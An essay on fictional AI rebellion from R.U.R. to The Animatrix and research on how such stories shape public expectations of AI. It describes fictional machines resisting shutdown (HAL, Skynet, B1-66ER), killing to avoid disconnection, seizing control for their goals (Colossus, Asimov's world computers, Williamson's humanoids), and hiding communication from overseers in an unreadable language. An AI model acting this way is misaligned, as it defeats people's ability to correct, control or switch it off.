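# Stories of AI rebellion, from R.U.R. to The Animatrix, and their influence on what the public expects of AI

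## Why machines rebel in fiction, and how stories might change opinion

A rebellion story is fiction in which artificial beings disobey, fight or replace the humans who made them. Writers have told such stories since at least the 1920s, when the Czech playwright Karel Čapek brought the word "robot" into use with *R.U.R.*, a play about manufactured workers who wipe out nearly all of humanity. Novels, films, games and animation have retold the story many times. Do these stories change what people expect artificial intelligence to do, or what they think the law should allow or forbid AI systems to do?

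### Three plots and the policies they suggest

The answer depends partly on which story people have in mind, because fictional machines turn on humans for different reasons. Three plots cover most of the well-known films:

- Revolt over mistreatment: machines rebel because humans own them, abuse them or deny them a say over their own lives. In "The Second Renaissance" (2003), a pair of animated shorts, humans refuse machines any standing and a war follows.
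- Defence against shutdown: a machine turns on people because they try to switch it off or destroy it. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the military network Skynet starts a nuclear war after its operators try to pull the plug.
- Takeover for a purpose: a machine seizes control because control serves the goal its makers gave it, and it has no grievance against anyone. In *I, Robot* (2004), a central computer with orders to protect humans concludes that it has to rule them.

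Films often mix these motives. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL kills astronauts after it learns that they may disconnect it, but it also says that they were endangering the mission. The motives overlap because a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off before it reaches that goal. The plots can be roughly sorted by what the humans could have done differently. If freeing the machines would have prevented the war, the story is a revolt over mistreatment. If not trying to switch the machine off would have been enough, it is a defence against shutdown. If only different original instructions would have helped, it is a takeover for a purpose.

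That test also shows why the plots suggest different policies. Someone who takes *I, Robot* seriously should want developers to choose goals carefully, but has no particular reason to want machines treated kindly, because the film's computer doesn't act out of resentment. Someone who takes Skynet seriously should worry about whether the off switch works and what weapons the machine controls when people try to use it. Stories about machines that revolt over mistreatment suggest treating machines better, and perhaps granting AI rights, meaning legal or moral claims held by an AI system itself, such as a claim to own property or not to be destroyed.

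Discussions of AI rights also involve legal personhood and sentience. Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties under the law, as people and companies do. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. An entity can have one without the other. A company is a legal person but feels nothing. Most people consider dogs sentient, and many countries punish cruelty to them, but a dog cannot own a house. So a person could support a ban on cruelty to AI systems but oppose personhood for them, or accept a narrow kind of personhood, such as for signing contracts, while thinking that no machine feels anything. Fiction tends to combine these ideas in one character who suffers, pleads and demands citizenship.

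The mistreatment plot also mixes two arguments for treating machines well. The moral argument is that hurting machines is wrong because they can suffer. The prudential argument is that mistreated machines may fight back, and it applies even to machines that are not sentient, as long as they act as if they had interests. A viewer of the same film can instead conclude that nobody should build machines capable of wanting freedom. The plot therefore does not determine which policy the audience will favour, and researchers cannot distinguish these reactions with a survey that records only "fear of AI".

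### How a story could change an opinion

Researchers have proposed several routes from fiction to opinion, and they predict different things.

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a medium or genre gradually shifts beliefs about the real world. The American communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s to explain the effects of television. Researchers usually ask people how much they watch, then compare what heavy and light viewers believe. A First Look, a textbook outline, gives a classic result in which heavy viewers thought that 5% of society worked in law enforcement, while light viewers thought 1%. Television shows many police, so the heavy viewers probably absorbed their estimate from it. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who have watched fictional machines turn on their makers for thirty years will think a real revolt more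 likely than people who have not.

When researchers find cultivation effects, the effects tend to be modest. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) pooled 460 results from 66 independent samples and found an overall effect size of .123. If that figure is a correlation, the usual measure in this field, media use accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in people's beliefs. The effects were larger for exposure to specific types of content than for general use, which slightly supports the idea that a single genre such as science fiction could matter. But the pooled studies concerned social media, so they are only weak evidence of how large the effects of films might be.

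Framing, by contrast, means presenting an issue so that one interpretation stands out. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, give the example of a news report that connects tax policy to unemployment. Readers who accept the connection will then judge a tax by its effect on jobs. A film that presents robots as slaves similarly connects machines with abolition, and a viewer might apply that connection when judging whether a company may delete a chatbot that begs it not to. Scheufele and Tewksbury think that framing probably requires attention and that mere exposure is less likely to be enough. If so, a two-hour film that people have chosen to watch may frame an issue more effectively than a news item they skim, although they were writing about news, and applying their work to fiction is an inference.

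They also complain that many supposed framing studies compare messages with different content, such as financial risks against social consequences, and that if every difference of content counts as a frame, the word covers nearly all persuasion. This matters for research on films because two films about robots never differ in framing alone. They also have different actors, music and endings, so if one film changes opinions more than the other, it is hard to name the cause.

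Priming is bringing something to mind just before a question, which may change the answer. *Agenda‐Setting, Priming, and Framing* (Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke, 2016) describes how people base a judgement on an idea that is prominent in their minds at the time. For example, someone who has just seen a trailer for a Terminator film may answer a survey question about military drones by considering whether the drones could turn on their owners. A day earlier, the same person would have thought of civilian deaths. Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish priming, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it. Because priming depends on what is easy to recall, it could produce a clear effect in a laboratory that disappears once people stop thinking about the film.

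Fiction can also serve as a shared reference in conversation. For *Science fiction fears?* (2008), Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales about genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology. The participants named more than 40 books and films. They mostly used the titles as shorthand, often ironically. One woman said the phrase "Franken foods" made her laugh because it made her picture monster carrots chasing people down the street; for her, the reference discredited the fear. When participants argued that a frightening story might come true, they cited real events as support, such as the thalidomide scandal or the nuclear bomb.

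Across the three technologies, the amount of fiction about each was a poor guide to how much people feared it. The groups worried most about GM crops, though they could hardly name a story about them (when the facilitators pressed, people in three groups came up with Jack and the Beanstalk). They worried least about nanotechnology, which many of them knew mainly from films and television. This doesn't show that science fiction calms people down, because GM crops had also had years of hostile news coverage that tied them to multinational companies, and the stories about nanotechnology included plenty of medical miracles. None of the three technologies was AI, however, and stories about AI have a stock villain that stories about nanotechnology mostly lack.

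People can share a reference to a film without having seen it. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest about AI and robots. Roughly a third of them named a well-known title instead of describing what they meant, trusting the interviewer to understand. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This is a problem for the cultivation method, which compares heavy with light viewers. If light viewers also learn the plot of *The Terminator* through jokes and headlines, the comparison will understate whatever effect the stories have.

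### Picturing a future and expecting it

An expectation is what a person thinks is likely to happen, which can differ from what they can imagine. Vicsek and Pinter built their interviews around this difference, asking students to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asking separately what they thought would really happen. The students readily described bad futures, drawing on films, but struggled to say much about good ones. Yet most did not expect the bad futures to arrive as the films show them, and tended to place them one or two centuries away.

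So people can imagine an event vividly and still think it unlikely. It is disputed whether the vivid image still makes the event seem more likely than it otherwise would. *Learning From Fiction* (2009), an article on emerging technologies such as nanotechnology and biotechnology, draws on psychological research to argue that fiction can affect beliefs about which developments are most likely. Vicsek and Pinter found a weaker effect, in which students typically rejected the film's scenario but thought a milder form of the same problem could be real. A few reacted against what they saw as relentless negativity and came to view AI more favourably.

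People's expectations about AI don't determine their views on policy. A person who puts the chance of a machine revolt at 1% might still want strict controls because the harm would be so large. Another might expect trouble and still oppose regulation. A change in what people can imagine is therefore weak evidence of a change in what they expect, and even weaker evidence of a change in how they would vote.

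### What each kind of evidence can show

Much writing about the influence of science fiction contains no evidence about audiences. Hughes and Kitzinger give the example of a 1999 article on how popular imagery influences public attitudes to cloning, which was not based on any research with the public. A close reading can establish what happens in a film and what interpretations it invites, but not what viewers believed afterwards.

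Surveys of the public can correlate viewing with attitudes, but people choose what they watch. Someone who already finds technology exciting, or distrusts it, may seek out science fiction for that reason. Age or gender may also influence both viewing and attitudes. Researchers can adjust only for the traits they have measured. Following the same people for years would help show whether viewing or belief changes first, but A First Look lists the lack of such studies among the main weaknesses of cultivation research.

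A randomised experiment deals with self-selection. If chance decides who watches a robot uprising and who watches something neutral, a difference in their answers too large to be luck comes from what they watched. Such experiments are less realistic, though, because they usually test one brief exposure and measure opinions straight afterwards. Nearly every adult in the comparison group has also met the idea of a robot uprising many times before, so the experiment measures what one more clip adds to decades of exposure. A result near zero would be compatible with a large effect that happened in childhood.

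Interviews and focus groups can show how people use stories when they reason, which a tick-box survey misses, but they can't show how common this is. Vicsek and Pinter's students were 19 to 23 years old, lived in one city and studied non-technical subjects, so percentages from that group can't be generalized to Hungary or the world. People also can't reliably report what has influenced them. Eight of the 60 students said that science fiction had not affected them, but seven of those eight brought it up unprompted. Still, mentioning a film doesn't prove that it influenced someone. Hughes and Kitzinger suggest treating such talk partly as a way for people to present themselves as viewers who know fact from fiction.

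When an experiment does find a difference, the next thing to know is its size. Psychologists often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores spread around the mean:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the group means and $s$ is a standard deviation pooled from both groups. Dividing by $s$ lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

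In an invented example, one group watches a clip of a robot uprising, another watches a nature film, and everyone then rates their fear of AI from 0 to 100. The means are 54 and 50 and the standard deviation in each group is 20, so *d* = 4/20 = 0.2, a typical value. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the uprising scores 4 points higher on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or about 28. If the scores follow bell curves, the person who saw the uprising will have the higher score about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the clip had no effect. For comparison, *How to Make Sense of Reliability?* repeats a well-known illustration in which the man is taller than the woman on 92 of 100 blind dates.

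Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual labels for values of *d*, small for 0.2, medium for 0.5 and large for 0.8, and warns that they are arbitrary. A small effect can have large consequences; his example is a programme that reliably reduces suicides with a *d* of only 0.1. Small effects on opinion could matter too. Suppose that in the invented experiment everyone who scores above 60 wants a ban on some kind of AI. About 31% of the nature-film group would then support the ban, compared with 38% of the group that saw the uprising. That seven-point gap could decide a referendum if it lasted until the vote.

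## Robot revolts from R.U.R. to The Matrix, 1920–1999

Stories in which an artificial being turns on its maker are older than the word "robot". In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life, finds it hideous and runs away. The creature learns to speak and read, secretly helps a poor family, and is beaten when it shows itself to them. Later it kills Victor's young brother. It tells Victor that misery made it a fiend, and promises that if he makes it a female companion, the pair will go to South America and trouble nobody. Victor agrees, then tears the half-finished companion apart, partly because the two might have children who would threaten humanity. The creature then commits more murders, which Victor could have prevented by keeping his side of the bargain, if the creature was telling the truth.

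### R.U.R. and robots that learn to suffer

Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* in 1920, and by 1923 it had been translated into about thirty languages. He credited the word "robot" to his brother Josef, a painter. In a 1933 newspaper piece, printed in English in Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022), he recalls telling Josef that he could call his artificial workers *laboři*, but that it seemed too literal. Josef, who had a brush in his mouth, told him to call them *roboti* and went on painting. Dictionaries often trace the word to *robota*, a Czech term for the labour that serfs owed their lords. Bolton, in *Prove You're Not a Robot* (2024), thinks it more likely that Josef swapped a Latin root for a Slavic one. But Čapek was thinking about slavery at the time. A few months before he published the play, he reviewed a book about labour and described machines as "slaves of iron" that had made human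 slaves unnecessary.

The robots in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* are made of artificial living matter. In Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's English version (Čapek, 1923), a factory on a remote island mixes this matter in vats, spins nerves in a mill and sells the finished workers for $150 each, including clothes. Their designer left out everything that did not contribute to work, so they have no tastes, no fear of death and almost no sense of pain.

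In R.U.R., Helena Glory, a president's daughter, arrives on behalf of the Humanity League, which has over 200,000 members and wants to free the robots and pay them wages. The managers find this funny. They have already let nearly a hundred missionaries, anarchists and others who hoped to save them talk to the robots, because the robots remember everything they hear but don't act on it. Hallemeier, who is in charge of training the robots, asks what they would buy with their wages, since they will eat pineapples or straw with equal indifference. When Helena refuses to believe that a typist called Sulla is a robot, the general manager, Harry Domin, offers to have Sulla cut open to prove it, and Sulla doesn't object. Helena has no good answer, because wages and freedom are useful only to someone who wants something, and the robots don't seem to want anything.

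The humans then give the robots desires. Dr Gall, who heads the experimental department, is already developing pain nerves "for industrial reasons", because a robot that feels nothing will put its hand in a machine and break its fingers. He admits that pain won't make the robots happier. Years later Helena, who has married Domin, asks Gall to give them souls. She hopes that if they are more like people, they will understand people and be unable to hate them. Gall says he can change only their bodies, and he secretly alters a few hundred robots, mainly by making them more irritable. The robots' capacity to suffer therefore comes partly from accident prevention and partly from Helena's sympathy, rather than from cruelty.

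Gall made one of these robots, Radius, more intelligent than the rest. Radius smashes some statues and asks to go to the stamping mill, where the company destroys defective robots. He jumps when Gall pricks his hand with a needle. Helena suggests he could be in charge of other robots, and he replies that he wants to be master over people. She saves him from the mill anyway, and he later leads the attack on the island.

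By then people have taught the robots to fight. When American workers revolted and smashed robots, other people gave the robots firearms to use against them. Governments then bought robots as soldiers, which killed more than 700,000 civilians in one war. Human births have also stopped, and nobody in the play can explain why. In the manifesto that starts their revolution, the robots declare that they are stronger and more intelligent than humans, whom they call parasites, but they mention no ill-treatment. They order every robot to kill all humans, spare the factories and go back to work.

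The besieged managers argue about who is to blame for the revolt. Gall blames both his own alterations to the robots and the Europeans who turned robots into soldiers. Busman, the business manager, calculates that only one robot in a million has been altered, so he blames the number of robots, which he says was set by customer demand. Alquist, the builder, blames everyone in the room for pursuing profit and progress. Helena admits that Gall acted at her request. Bolton points out that Čapek lets different characters explain events without settling on one explanation.

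The robots' explanation for destroying humanity differs between translations of Čapek's *R.U.R.* In the 1923 version, Radius tells Alquist that the robots had learnt everything and could do everything, and another robot says that they had to become the masters. In David Wyllie's translation of a fuller text, one robot also says, "You gave us weapons," and later that robots used to be machines but that pain and horror have changed them. Another adds that they now have a soul. In both versions, a robot tells Alquist to read history, because becoming human requires killing and domination. Bolton calls the cuts in the early English versions "drastic and unacceptable". The cuts make the robots of 1923 sound mainly like conquerors and less like people damaged by a war.

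The robots win but can't make any more robots, because Helena has burned the formula. They spare Alquist because he works with his hands, and a year later they beg him to rediscover the formula. Eight million robots have died in that year, and the rest will wear out within twenty years. Alquist, who is no scientist, fails. But two robots, Primus and one also named Helena, have begun to laugh and to protect each other. When Alquist threatens to dissect one of them, each offers to die in the other's place. He calls them Adam and Eve and lets them go.

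It is unclear whether freeing the robots in *R.U.R.* would have prevented the war. In the first act they want nothing, so freedom would have changed very little. Radius's refusal to work for humans sounds like a demand for freedom, but he also wants to rule them. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* stresses how much Čapek owed to *Frankenstein*, and quotes an English text in which Radius declares, "Mankind gave us too little life. We wanted more life." Unlike Shelley's creature, though, Radius never offers to go away. An opponent of AI rights could cite the play because Helena, the robots' only advocate, asks for the change that produces their leader. A supporter could reply that Helena got the robots feelings but not freedom, which made them able to resent their continued servitude.

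Čapek was less interested in this question than later readers have been. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined a public discussion of the play in London, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to the online guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

### Asimov's safer robots

Isaac Asimov, the American writer who did most to change the genre, thought *R.U.R.* was a terrible play, but immortal for introducing the word "robot". He began publishing robot stories in 1940, and later complained that the magazines of his youth had printed one story after another in which a robot destroyed its maker. He disliked what he took to be their moral, that people should not seek certain kinds of knowledge, and called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". He argued that people who make dangerous things usually think about the danger, which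 is why knives have handles and stairs have banisters, and that engineers who built robots would do the same.

His safety features were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in "Runaround" (1942). In paraphrase, and in order of priority, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
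3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Self-preservation comes last in Asimov's Three Laws, so a robot ordered to switch itself off has to comply, even if it would rather continue. That should prevent a robot from resisting shutdown just to preserve itself. But if the robot believes that people will come to harm once it is off, the First Law outranks the order and the robot should refuse.

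The laws fail in "Runaround" because Asimov's robots weigh them against one another. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. One of them gives the order casually, so the Second Law affects Speedy only weakly. The manufacturer has also strengthened the Third Law in this model because it was expensive. Chemicals near the selenium pool endanger Speedy, and the Third Law pushes him back harder as he gets closer. He circles the pool for hours at the distance where the two laws balance, babbling as if drunk, while the engineers' time runs out. Increasing the danger only makes him circle farther out. One engineer then walks into the deadly sunlight where Speedy can see him, and the First Law overrides the other two.

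Speedy means no harm, and the engineers could have avoided the problem by giving a firmer order. Asimov came closer to Čapek's subject in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), in which a company builds some robots without the part of the First Law that forbids harm through inaction. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin is horrified and explains that any robot, being superior to humans in some respects, would naturally resent taking orders from an inferior, and that only the First Law keeps it slavish. Her account sounds a lot like Radius's manifesto. So Asimov did not dispute that an intelligent servant might have a motive for revolt. He imagined an engineering fix that stopped the servant from acting on that motive, and he mostly left aside whether anyone was entitled to install one.

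In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers that run the world economy conclude that the First Law obliges them to protect humanity as a whole. They quietly arrange for people who oppose them to lose their jobs or influence, while doing as little damage as possible. Calvin, the heroine, works out that the machines have taken control and is pleased, because she believes they will prevent wars and know better than people do what is good for people.

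In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), sleek black machines called humanoids arrive in a small American town and offer free help. Their instructions are to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over anything risky, such as driving or using sharp kitchen knives, and since most things worth doing carry some risk, people soon have very little left to do. If someone is unhappy about this, the humanoids treat the unhappiness as a harm and operate on the person's brain.

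The humanoids' inventor, an old man called Sledge, built them after a war devastated his home planet. He put their central controls out of human reach because he expected people to misuse them. When he tries to destroy the controls, the humanoids stop him and operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of what he was trying to do. Underhill, the salesman who has been sheltering Sledge, sees the result and hurries to assure the humanoids that he himself is perfectly happy, and the story ends with him sitting with his hands folded.

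The humanoids have no grievance to avenge, so neither rights nor kindness would have helped. Williamson shows why a goal like theirs is hard to correct later. Once Sledge has told the machines to protect people from harm and made them safe from interference, they see his attempt to fix the mistake as a symptom of illness. Asimov's First Law has the same problem. A robot that may not stand by while a human comes to harm has a reason to stop people from skiing, and whether it does so depends on how its makers define harm.

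### Robots that ask for standing

Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*, a Japanese comic that began in the early 1950s and became a television cartoon in 1963, starts with a rejection much like Frankenstein's. A scientist, Dr Tenma, loses his young son in an accident and builds a robot that looks like him. When he realises the robot will never grow up, he turns against it and sells it to a circus. A kinder scientist rescues the robot, Astro, who spends most of the series protecting people and keeping the peace between them and other robots. The law in this world requires robots to serve humans and not hurt them, while many humans bully robots and treat them as property.

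In the mid-1960s story "The Blue Knight", Tezuka put Astro's loyalty under more strain. The Blue Knight is a robot who attacks people for abusing robots and calls on robots to join him in a nation of their own, Robotania. The authorities respond by turning on robots in general, including innocent ones. Astro, who would normally fight such a rebel, comes to side with the robots. The revolt is much more clearly about mistreatment than the one in *R.U.R.*, because the abuse comes first and the Knight names it as his reason. The story also gave robots their own state nearly forty years before the machine city of Zero One in "The Second Renaissance". The robots' desire to leave human society needn't by itself lead to a massacre, but a separate state gives frightened humans a territory to attack.

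In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), the robot Andrew Martin seeks freedom through the law rather than revolt. The family that owns him discovers that he can carve wood beautifully, sells his work, and lets him keep half the money. After many years he asks to buy his freedom with it. His owner takes this badly, and opponents argue in court that freedom means nothing to a robot. The judge rules that nobody has a right to deny freedom to an object with a mind advanced enough to understand and want it.

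The ruling gives Andrew less protection than he expected. One day two young men order him to take off his clothes and talk about making him dismantle himself for fun. The Second Law compels him to obey, and the Third is too weak to save him. A member of the family arrives and scares the men off. The family then campaigns for a law against ordering robots to harm themselves, but until they eventually win it, Andrew is legally free and nobody has a legal duty not to destroy him.

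Andrew later replaces his metal body with an organic one and asks the world government to recognise him as a man. He concludes that people will never accept this while he is immortal, so he has a surgeon alter his brain to run down slowly. The government declares him human on his two-hundredth birthday, and he dies soon afterwards. Asimov had moved a long way from portraying robots as well-designed appliances. Andrew never threatens anybody, and the story relies entirely on the moral argument for treating him well. But he wins recognition by becoming as human as possible, so the story leaves open what a court should do for a machine that wants rights without giving up its immortality.

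The replicants of *Blade Runner* (1982) are artificial humans whom people use as slave labour in space, and they have no legal recourse. After a group of them mutinied on a colony, governments banned replicants from Earth and authorised special police, called blade runners, to kill any they found there. The film never shows the mutiny or explains its cause. At the start of the story, several replicants have hijacked a shuttle, killed the people on board and come to Earth because they are about to die. Their makers feared that they would develop emotions of their own, so they limited their lifespan to four years as a precaution.

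The replicants' leader, Roy Batty, finds the head of the company that made him and asks for more life, as Radius had sixty years earlier in the text that Jordan quotes. His maker explains that this is technically impossible, and Batty kills him. The replicants break into the company because of their four-year limit, which was meant as a safety measure. Without it, they would still have been slaves with every reason to escape. Towards the end, as the blade runner Deckard hangs from a roof, Batty tells him that being a slave means living in fear, then pulls him up. Philip K. Dick's androids in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the novel behind the film, lack empathy and get much less sympathy. The film turned Dick's fugitives into an argument for comparing androids to slaves, a comparison that later critics have attacked.

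### Computers that people try to switch off

From the late 1960s, the best-known rebels were often computers without bodies, in charge of ships or missiles. Their conflicts with humans tended to begin over who had control rather than over work or wages.

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL predicts that part of the ship's antenna will fail, but the two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, retrieve the part and find nothing wrong with it. An identical computer on Earth also concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error and suggests putting the part back to see whether it fails. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them and agree that they will have to disconnect its higher functions if it is wrong, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

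HAL starts killing the crew only after it learns of the plan to disconnect it. It uses a pod to attack Poole outside the ship, and while Bowman is out trying to recover the body, it turns off the life support of three crew members who have been hibernating since before the voyage began. When Bowman asks to come back in, HAL tells him it knows about the plan and can't allow it, because the mission is too important. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL, which says it is afraid.

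In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the plan to disconnect HAL triggers the killings, but HAL's apparent mistake comes first, and the film never quite explains it. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Stanley Kubrick, explained it in his novel of the same name. HAL is designed to report information accurately, but its instructions require it to conceal the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. This conflict produces errors, which lead to the threat of disconnection. On that reading, different instructions would have prevented both the errors and the killings, and HAL's defence against shutdown is only the last stage of the problem.

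In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer, Colossus, control of its nuclear missiles and deliberately seals it inside a mountain, where nobody can tamper with it or switch it off. Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet system, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. The two exchange mathematics, then develop a language that their makers can't read. Alarmed, the American and Soviet leaders cut the link. Colossus demands that they restore it, and when they refuse, both computers launch missiles. The leaders give in, but too late to stop one missile from destroying a Soviet oil complex.

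Colossus first uses its weapons after people cut one of its communication lines, before anyone has tried to turn it off. People later try to overload it and secretly disarm its missiles, and it kills people in response to both attempts. It also announces that it will rule the world, abolish war and solve problems such as famine, and threatens to kill anyone who interferes. Its makers had asked it to prevent war, and it does so by taking control of the world.

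Skynet, the computer in the Terminator films, has a different motive in the first film than in the second. In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that the military connected a new defence computer to everything and trusted it to run everything, as in *WarGames* the year before. The computer became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and decided almost instantly to exterminate them. Reese mentions no attempt to switch it off, but he was born after the war and presents the story as what people say.

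In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator tells Sarah Connor that Skynet will take over American strategic defence in August 1997 and begin learning very fast. When it becomes self-aware later that month, its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russians will fire back and kill its enemies in America, and about three billion people die in the war.

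HAL kills only after humans move to disconnect it, and from Terminator 2 (1991) onwards, Skynet attacks only after humans try to shut it down. Both are still often remembered as simply evil. Someone who saw only The Terminator (1984) would be right to remember Skynet as a machine that woke up and chose genocide, because in that film, as far as anyone knows, it makes its decision before humans try to disconnect it.

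In the stories of both HAL and Skynet, people gave a machine control over something lethal before they knew how they would take that control back, and the killing began when they tried. This order of events does not show that the people were wrong to try, or that the machines killed only in self-defence. Bowman and Poole had good reason to think that the computer in charge of their air supply was unreliable, so leaving HAL alone would have been reckless. The three sleeping astronauts HAL killed had taken no part in the plan to disconnect it. Skynet might have survived by disabling its off switch or threatening its operators, but it went on hunting people for decades after they could no longer reach it.

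### The Matrix

*The Matrix* (1999) is set long after a war between humans and machines. The machines grow humans in pods to harvest their energy, and keep their minds occupied with a simulation of the late twentieth century. Morpheus, who leads a small crew of escaped humans, tells the hero, Neo, how this happened, but warns him that they have only fragments of information. He says that early in the twenty-first century, people celebrated the creation of an artificial intelligence, which then produced a race of machines. He doesn't know which side started the war that followed, but he knows that humans darkened the sky, because the machines ran on solar power and people believed they couldn't survive without it.

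In The Matrix, the only act of the war that Morpheus can attribute to either side is the humans' scorching of the sky, which amounts to an attempt to switch off every machine on Earth at once. If people did it before the machines had attacked anyone, the story resembles Skynet's. If they did it because they were already losing, it doesn't show how the fighting began. The machines' later treatment of humans doesn't show who was at fault either, because they needed a new source of energy in both cases.

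Agent Smith, the only machine that talks at length in The Matrix, doesn't explain the war's origins either. A program that polices the simulation, he compares humanity to a virus and tells Morpheus that the future belongs to the machines. He complains about the smell of the simulated world and badly wants to leave it. He never mentions humans owning or mistreating machines, and he doesn't claim that humans started the war. He despises humans, so he would have good reason to mention past mistreatment if he knew of any, but the Wachowskis, who wrote and directed the film, give him no lines about the past except on the history of the simulation. Nobody in the film says what the machines wanted before the war or whether they had asked humans for it.

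## The Second Renaissance, 2003

Four years after The Matrix, the Wachowskis told the history behind it in "The Second Renaissance", two animated shorts of a little over nine minutes each. The machines at first make no demands, but later ask for a seat at the United Nations. Humans refuse, attack them with nuclear weapons and lose the war.

### Making and reception

The shorts belong to *The Animatrix*, an anthology of nine animated films set in the world of *The Matrix*. The project began when the Wachowskis travelled to Japan to promote the 1999 film and met several anime directors whose work had influenced it. They wrote the story of "The Second Renaissance", and Mahiro Maeda scripted and directed it at Studio 4°C. Sketches of Time's *Robot Representatives From Zero One* notes that Maeda had worked on classics of Japanese animation such as *Castle in the Sky* (1986). The fan site Matrix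 Resolutions credits the writing to the Wachowskis with a rewrite by Maeda, so it is hard to say who was responsible for a particular detail.

CineMaterial, a film site, dates Part I to 4 February 2003. Part II came out free online in early May, when a blogger recommended it as "dark and grim" in a post titled *Animatrix* (2003). The whole anthology went on sale on 3 June and sold 2.7 million copies, bringing in $68 million. That is a lot for a set of experimental shorts, but *The Matrix* had taken more than $400 million in cinemas. Most people who know that machines rule the world of *The Matrix* have probably never seen *The Second Renaissance*, which shows how the war started.

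Critics liked the anthology better than the two live-action sequels. SF Encyclopedia's *Animatrix, The* describes the nine films as probably the most rewarding part of a "largely disappointing" campaign. In *The Animatrix*, a review for Locus Online, Person (2003) called "The Second Renaissance" the intellectual centrepiece of the disc but thought it contained stupider mistakes than the first film. Several of his complaints concern gaps in the story's explanation of what caused the war, which matter to anyone who wants to draw a lesson from it.

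### From servants to enemies

The story opens in the twenty-first century. Humans have built intelligent robots in their own image, and grow idle and vain while the robots do the work. Hundreds of robots haul containers up ramps with ropes, like slaves in a picture of ancient Egypt. Person asks why a society with robots has no cranes. The humans give the robots neither respect nor legal standing, and the robots keep working. Giving them some protection at this stage would have required little sacrifice, but the robots haven't asked for any and nobody proposes it.

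The first robot to resist is a household servant, B1-66ER. Its owner decides to have it destroyed and replaced with a newer model, according to The Matrix 101's fan guide to *The Animatrix*. B1-66ER kills him, his dogs and the mechanic who has come to deactivate it. The Australian museum ACMI summarises Part I as a revolt by machines that desired "autonomy and freedom", but B1-66ER says only that it did not want to die. It had apparently put up with everything else, and the killing, taken on its own, is a defence against shutdown.

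A companion comic, "Bits and Pieces of Information", gives a fuller account of the case. The Wachowskis wrote it for the Matrix website before they made the shorts. According to the fan-written Matrix Wiki, the owner is a millionaire named Gerrard Krause, the mechanic is Martin Koots of ReTool and Die, and the dogs are chihuahuas. Krause complains that the robot is too loud and too slow. In dialogue that Matrix Resolutions reproduces, B1-66ER tells the court that it reviewed its entire performance record and was "unable to duplicate Mr. Krause's conclusion".

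Krause could easily have given up the robot, because other people wanted it. Matrix Wiki reports that civil rights activists later tried to buy it from the state, which refused. B1-66ER had fewer options. It might have run away, but anyone who found it could have returned it to its owner, and it had no court to appeal to. That may explain why it attacked Krause, but not why it attacked the dogs or Koots, a workman who had come to do a lawful job.

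At the trial, the prosecution argues that owners have a right to destroy their property. B1-66ER pleads self-defence. In most legal systems, self-defence justifies force only against an unlawful threat, and an owner may lawfully scrap a machine. The plea can therefore succeed only if the robot has some right not to be destroyed, which is what the two sides dispute. The court rules against B1-66ER and orders its destruction.

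The trial itself is strange, since nobody prosecutes a faulty machine for murder. The state holds the robot to a duty not to kill people but denies it any right not to be killed. American slave states did much the same when they classed people as property but tried them for crimes. The court could have taken a middle course, such as convicting B1-66ER of killing Koots while ruling that owners need a good reason to destroy a robot that objects.

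Robots and human sympathisers protest in the streets after the verdict. The authorities use deadly force against both groups, and governments order the destruction of robots everywhere, including millions that have never hurt anyone. Humans could have recalled the B1 series or regulated how owners dispose of unwanted machines, but they refuse to treat the killing as the act of one robot. Part I shows a mob beating a female-looking android and tearing off its skin while it cries, "I'm real."

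The surviving robots leave and found their own country, Zero One, in the Middle East. Person complains that the film never explains how they managed this while the whole world was hunting them. The gap matters because the governments must at some point have stopped the extermination, or at least failed to finish it. Separation works for a while. Tezuka's Blue Knight had wanted the same separation for his robots in the 1960s, but Zero One also trades with the humans its robots left behind.

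Zero One makes better artificial intelligence and consumer goods, its currency soars, and the currencies of human nations collapse. Person, who believes little else in the film, finds this part almost believable. Human governments could have taxed imports and used the money to support people who lost their livelihoods. Zero One could have limited its exports or spread its factories around. Nothing in the film suggests that either side tried. The crisis comes from people buying goods they presumably wanted rather than from cruelty to machines, although earlier cruelty is the reason all this industry is in a foreign country.

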